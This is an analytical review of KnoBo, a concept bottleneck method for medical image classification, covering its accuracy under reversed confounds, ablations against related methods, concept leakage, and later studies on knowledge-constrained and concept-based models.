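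The consistent direction of the results across ten datasets makes KnoBo's overall advantage unlikely to be an accident of training. The precise size of the gain on any one dataset is less certain, because reversed-test results can vary widely between training runs. Müller and Berens trained each model five times on different portions of their data. On retinal scans with an artificial confound, their ordinary network averaged an AUROC of 74% when the pattern was reversed, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

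### The cost on ordinary data

On the five ordinary X-ray datasets, KnoBo's accuracy averaged 73.1%, compared with 73.8% for the linear probe and 70.2% for the fine-tuned transformer. The probe's 0.7-point lead over KnoBo is smaller than the standard error of KnoBo's average, which is about 0.9 points. On Pneumonia and Open-i, KnoBo had the highest accuracy of any method tested.

KnoBo's average includes a clear loss on COVID-QU, where it scored 88.0% and the linear probe scored 94.9%. With 2,114 test images, that difference is well beyond sampling error. Without COVID-QU, KnoBo's average would be slightly higher than the probe's, at 69.4% against 68.6%.

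KnoBo loses more accuracy on skin lesions, averaging 78.1% compared with 82.8% for the linear probe and 84.3% for the fine-tuned transformer. The transformer beats KnoBo on four of the five datasets, including HAM10000 (87.1% to 78.2%). On the fifth, UWaterloo, both got 15 of the 20 test images right. Without this tiny dataset, the transformer's average lead over KnoBo grows from 6.2 points to nearly eight.

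It is hard to tell how much useful medical information KnoBo loses on these datasets. Random splits preserve accidental patterns, so KnoBo's lower accuracy could come partly from ignoring those patterns and partly from missing real signs of disease. The team attributes the skin results to the limited GPT-4V descriptions. If that is right, KnoBo is missing real signs in the skin images.

The paper also concludes that KnoBo is the best method overall when the confounded and ordinary datasets are given equal weight. On X-rays, KnoBo leads both the transformer and the linear probe by more than five points. On skin lesions, it leads the transformer by 0.3 points, 78.2% to 77.9%, or by about 0.6 with the arithmetic corrected. Someone who expected strong confounds to be rare would give the ordinary datasets more weight and prefer the transformer for skin lesions.

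### No test at an unseen hospital

Scheffler motivates the research with AI systems that learn from patients at one hospital and then work poorly elsewhere. None of the 20 datasets tests this directly. In NIH-CheXpert and ISIC-hospital, the classifier trains on images from both sources, and the test changes only which diagnosis comes from which source. The ordinary datasets don't test it either, because their splits are random.

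A transfer test would train a classifier on patients with each diagnosis at one hospital and test it on similar patients at another, without introducing a confound. The team had suitable data, since NIH-CXR and CheXpert both include atelectasis and effusion. This test would measure how well KnoBo works with unfamiliar scanners and patients, which is a different problem from avoiding reliance on a hospital's identity after training on its images.

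KnoBo's X-ray experiments involve some transfer between hospitals. Its grounding functions are trained on MIMIC-CXR, a Boston dataset, and then score images from the NIH and Stanford. But the transformer and the linear probe also start from a backbone trained on the Boston images, and all three methods are then trained on labelled images from the same sources as the test set. The experiments therefore don't show whether KnoBo would lose less accuracy than a linear probe at a hospital whose images neither was trained on.

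## Whether medical knowledge explains the gain, and what later studies found

Unlike a linear probe, KnoBo uses medical documents, concept labels, a bottleneck and a parameter prior. Any of these could explain its higher reversed-test accuracy. Yang and colleagues also tested three other methods that share some of these parts, and comparing the results gives a rough estimate of what each part contributes.

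### Labels, bottleneck or documents?

Language-shaped learning (LSL) uses KnoBo's concept labels but has no bottleneck. The team continued training the medical backbone on pairs of an image and a concept. If *s* is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the concept's text vector, the loss for one pair is:

- max(0, 0.6 − *s*) if the image contains the concept
- *s* if it does not

Training pushes the similarity up to at least 0.6 for present concepts and down for absent ones. The team then trained a linear probe on the image features. These features should represent signs such as lung opacity better than before, but the probe can still use anything else they contain.

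PCBM-h, a hybrid concept bottleneck model, uses the same PubMed concepts as KnoBo but adds a second path that predicts the label directly from the unnamed features. LaBo, the group's earlier method, has no such path. PCBM-h and LaBo both use CLIP similarities as concept scores.

The table shows the average accuracies, in per cent.

| Method | X-rays, in-domain | X-rays, reversed | X-rays, ordinary | Skin, in-domain | Skin, reversed | Skin, ordinary |
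|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| LSL | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
| PCBM-h | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |
| LaBo | 93.5 | 34.8 | 72.1 | 89.9 | 51.4 | 80.0 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

On the reversed X-ray tests, KnoBo beats the linear probe by 28.1 points, and LSL, which has no bottleneck, beats it by 24.4. On skin lesions, KnoBo gains 18.4 points and LSL gains 7.0. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the concept labels explain most of the X-ray gain, and that the bottleneck explains more of the skin gain.

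KnoBo's lead over LSL comes mostly from the two datasets in which the confound is the source of the image. On NIH-CheXpert, KnoBo scores 52.3% and LSL 31.8%. On ISIC-hospital, KnoBo scores 77.5% and LSL 27.9%, which is about the same as the linear probe. On the other four X-ray datasets, LSL averages 60.9% and KnoBo 60.4%, and LSL beats KnoBo by 15 points on NIH-age. On the other four skin datasets, KnoBo leads LSL by only 3.6 points, and LSL achieves about 70% of KnoBo's gain over the linear probe.

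One plausible explanation is that medical questions rarely concern anything that identifies a scanner or camera. Their answers may therefore contain little information about where an image came from, while LSL's features may still contain a lot. Information about age and sex is harder to keep out of the answers.

LSL also differs from KnoBo in ways other than lacking the bottleneck. It changes the backbone, which KnoBo keeps frozen, and this may be why it scores almost seven points below the linear probe on ordinary X-rays. It also has no parameter prior. Without that prior, KnoBo's reversed-test accuracy on X-rays is 48.1%, seven points below LSL's, so the bottleneck alone does not put KnoBo ahead on that test.

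On skin lesions, another experiment suggests a smaller contribution from the concept labels. Replacing KnoBo's trained grounding functions with CLIP similarities gave a reversed-test accuracy of about 69.5%, as implied by the published averages, close to the full method's 70.5%. The labels and the rest of KnoBo's design may provide some of the same benefit, in which case the gain can't be divided exactly between them.

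The results for PCBM-h and LaBo show that interpretable concepts alone do not make a classifier robust. PCBM-h scores within 0.1 points of the linear probe on both sets of reversed tests, probably because its second path can use the same confounded features. LaBo does little better than the probe on X-rays and slightly worse on skin lesions, though on one skin-lesion test, ISIC-hospital, it scores 8.6% against the probe's 27.1%. Yang and colleagues attribute LaBo's weakness to its use of confounded training images to select concepts.

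The retrieved documents seem to matter least. With concepts that GPT-4 wrote without documents, KnoBo averages 72.9% on the confounded X-ray datasets when both pairings count equally, ten points above the linear probe. Using PubMed documents raises this only to 74.3%. Across all datasets, PubMed adds less than a point for either type of image. But GPT-4 can write sensible medical questions without documents, so this comparison measures the value of retrieval rather than of medical knowledge.

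### The missing control

To show that medical knowledge causes the gain, one would have to change only the knowledge. For example, the team could have trained KnoBo on 150 concepts irrelevant to diagnosis, or kept the medical concepts and reversed the signs in the parameter prior, but the paper reports neither test.

Without such a control, the gain could come from the model's constraints rather than from medical knowledge. Any bottleneck limits what the final layer can use, and the parameter prior makes it harder to fit the training data closely whether or not its signs are medically correct. If irrelevant concepts or reversed signs worked equally well, medical knowledge would not explain the gain, although the reported accuracy would still be correct.

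*Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (Xu, Konz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this control in intensive care. It introduces PhysioWorld, which predicts how patients' vital signs will respond to treatment. Doctors give drugs called vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure is falling, so a model trained on hospital records can wrongly learn that the drugs lower blood pressure. This association depends on how doctors choose doses and can fail where they choose them differently.

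PhysioWorld uses 70 rules for whether a drug raises or lowers a particular vital sign. It makes each prediction twice, once with the recorded doses and once with those doses set to zero, and treats the difference as the drugs' effect. It then sets to zero any part of that effect whose direction contradicts a rule. The rules cover only the direction of an effect, and the model learns the size from the records.

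The team then changed the rules while keeping the rest of the method the same. They measured skill on patients or treatment practices unlike those in training:

skill = 1 − (model's error / error from assuming that nothing changes)

| Rules | Skill |
|---|---|
| None | 0.053 |
| All 70 correct rules | 0.198 |
| 25% reversed | 0.121 |
| 50% reversed | 0.024 |
| All reversed | −0.058 |
| Rules assigned to the wrong drugs | 0.066 |
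| Directions estimated from the patient records | 0.005 |

The content of the knowledge clearly mattered in this case. Reversing every rule made the model perform worse than it did with no rules, and assigning the rules to the wrong drugs removed nearly all the benefit. The directions estimated from the records agreed with pharmacology for only 48% of the pairs, so the model could not have got the same help from its own confounded data.

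This makes the KnoBo team's explanation more plausible, but it does not test KnoBo. Pharmacology gives firmer rules than a language model's prediction of whether a visual feature counts for or against a diagnosis. PhysioWorld also enforces its rules, while KnoBo only penalises weights that depart from the expected signs. Xu and colleagues tried a penalty too, but when vasopressor use changed, it only reduced the typical error from 11.15 without any rules to 11.10, compared with 9.42 for the full method. The penalty did help with some other shifts, including a change in the patients' diseases.

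Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024) provide weaker evidence of the same kind for concept bottleneck models in *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*. They asked a pathologist to rank 11 concepts, such as granule colour, by their importance for recognising five types of white blood cell. Their training method encourages the model's prediction to change a lot when an important concept is removed and very little when an unimportant one is. They tested the model on two datasets with different stains and imaging equipment from the training data, and included a control with random rankings.

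On the first dataset, Scirep, the F1 score (a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) was 66.3 without rankings, 67.4 with random rankings and 70.5 with the pathologist's rankings. On the second, RaabinWBC, the scores were 54.5, 52.7 and 58.4. The pathologist's rankings scored highest on both datasets, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap with those of the model without rankings. Clinical knowledge also improved F1 on an unfamiliar set of skin images by 1.3 to 4.4 points, depending on the network.

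He, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, did not get the same benefit consistently with their own implementation of this training method. On the same unfamiliar skin dataset, it lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 62.1% with one backbone and from 62.9% to 62.3% with another. On RaabinWBC, it raised accuracy from 75.1% to 77.2% with the first backbone but lowered it from 37.4% to 16.7% with the second. Correct medical knowledge can evidently help a bottleneck model, but whether it does seems to depend on implementation details.

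### How a confound can survive the bottleneck

A concept score can contain more information than the concept's name suggests, which is called leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't cover. The model may therefore learn to encode evidence of spread in its score for tumour grade, and a doctor reading the score couldn't tell.

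KnoBo has some protection against leakage. Its grounding functions learn from reports and descriptions, not from the diagnoses in the confounded datasets, so training on those diagnoses can't add extra information to the scores. But the scores are probabilities calculated from the backbone's features, which may encode the patient's sex or position. Two patients who both have lung opacity could get scores of 0.71 and 0.78, and the difference could partly reflect their sex. By Parisini and colleagues' definition, a model is certain to be free of leakage if its concept and label predictors are trained independently and it converts each score to a yes or no before predicting the label. KnoBo does not convert its scores this way.

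Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the problem lies in the usual training objective. It rewards a score for containing information about its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. They express the missing condition as

*I*(*Z*; *X* | *C*) = 0

where *Z* is the score, *X* the image and *C* the true answer to the question. The formula means that, for someone who already knows the true answer, the score reveals nothing more about the image. Almudévar and colleagues propose adding a term to the training loss that pushes models towards this condition.

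Small amounts of leakage can add up. Suppose that each of 150 concept scores differs by 0.02 between men and women for reasons unrelated to the concept. This would hardly affect the accuracy of any one answer. But if the final layer gave each score a weight of 1 or −1 to match the direction of the difference, the differences would add up to 150 × 0.02 = 3, enough to change the probability of a diagnosis from 18% to 82%.

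The parameter prior should make this harder, because it pushes the signs of the weights toward medical associations rather than toward whatever separates men from women in the training data. This may partly explain why removing the prior lowers reversed-test accuracy on X-rays so much, but the paper doesn't measure leakage. A useful test would convert KnoBo's scores to yes or no and repeat the reversed tests. If accuracy rose, leakage would be a likely cause of the remaining errors. The conversion would not remove confounds that change the true answers, such as the effect of a patient's position on apparent heart size.

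Some concepts are questions about the confound itself, so they can reveal it without leakage. The medical students rejected two questions about location, "Is the lesion located on the surface of extremities?" and "Are skin lesions involving the face and scalp?" In ISIC-site, accurate answers to these questions would give the final layer the shortcut. KnoBo's largest gap on skin lesions between in-domain and reversed-test accuracy, 21.9 points, is also on ISIC-site. But the students reviewed lists from all five sources, and the paper doesn't report whether these two questions were in the PubMed list used for the main tests.

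Deleting such questions might not be enough. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, point out that the remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, and that retraining on the same biased data can bring the shortcut back. In one experiment, a bird classifier relied on background concepts such as "beach" and "sea". After the researchers removed the unwanted concepts and retrained the model normally, it began to rely on "water" and "bamboo".

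Their method, CBDebug, uses the scores of the unwanted concepts to find training images that follow the misleading pattern. It gives these images less weight, gives more weight to images that go against the pattern, and alters some images to weaken the association further. On ISIC skin images, with a language model choosing which concepts to remove, the average AUROC over three runs was:

| Version | AUROC (%) | Standard deviation |
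|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.3 | 3.7 |
| Concepts removed | 41.7 | 16.9 |
| Concepts removed, ordinary retraining | 37.7 | 5.9 |
| CBDebug | 58.0 | 11.6 |

Even CBDebug's result is only eight points better than guessing, and it varied a lot between runs. CBDebug would also be harder to use on KnoBo's confounded datasets, because they contain no counterexamples to weight more heavily.

### Evidence about concept bottlenecks in general

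None of the later studies discussed here reran KnoBo. The study by He and colleagues cites it but tests other concept bottleneck models. These studies can show whether the general approach tends to make classifiers more robust, but they can't confirm KnoBo's accuracy figures.

Yang and colleagues mention one parallel result, from 2023. They report that bottleneck models by An Yan and colleagues did well on X-rays from outside the training domain but lost a lot of accuracy within it. KnoBo's in-domain accuracy on X-rays is 5.5 points below the linear probe's, and Yang and colleagues present its better balance between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy as an advance.

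Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, found no general advantage for concept bottlenecks on non-medical images. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier with a bottleneck model built on the same backbone, using computer-generated images of birds and everyday objects. They changed the images either by adding noise to the code from which the generator makes an image or by switching concepts on and off, and measured how often each classifier changed its prediction.

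On birds, the bottleneck model changed its prediction more often than the ordinary classifier at every strength of both kinds of change. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers switched five concepts. On the original object images, both models almost never changed their predictions. The bottleneck model resisted deliberate attacks on the generator's code better than the ordinary classifier, but it was more vulnerable to attacks on the concepts. In a test with object images, it was slightly more stable than the ordinary classifier with a set of 27 concepts and slightly less stable with a set of 36.

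Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretability and robustness are separate goals. Their experiment is evidence against the broader idea that a classifier becomes more robust simply because people can read its concepts. It doesn't contradict KnoBo's results, because it changed generated images rather than reversing a confound, and it tested a bottleneck added to a frozen network, without KnoBo's medical grounding functions or parameter prior.

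He and colleagues offer a more practical reason to use concepts: they make a model easier to adjust for a new setting. Their method needs as few as four labelled images per class from the new setting and no further training. It compares the concept scores of these images with typical scores from the original data to find concepts that behave differently. It sets a concept's score to zero if the concept is unreliable for more than half the classes, and doubles the score if the concept normally helps identify a class but has become unstable.

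With four images per class, this raised accuracy on the unfamiliar skin dataset from 65.7% to 70.3% and lowered accuracy on the original dataset by less than a point. Fine-tuning with eight images per class gave 69.7% on the unfamiliar dataset but lowered accuracy on the original one from 75.3% to 61.4%. On Scirep, however, using four images per class raised the same type of network's accuracy only from 84.1% to 84.3%, while fine-tuning reached 88.0%.

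A similar correction might help KnoBo at a new hospital, but it would need labelled images from that hospital. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026), links between concepts and diseases set by a radiologist outperformed learned ones (AUROC 79.7% against 76.3%). The tests used data from a single source, so they don't show how such models perform at a new hospital.

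### Limits stated by the KnoBo team

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that KnoBo needs paired images and text and that "medical experts do not fail in these ways", and they recommend using models together with experts. KnoBo's concept scores could help by letting a doctor spot and correct a wrong answer. But if a score also contains hidden information about the patient's sex or the hospital, changing it could alter the diagnosis for reasons unrelated to the concept. The paper's human evaluation covers only the quality of the concepts, not whether doctors make better decisions with KnoBo's help.
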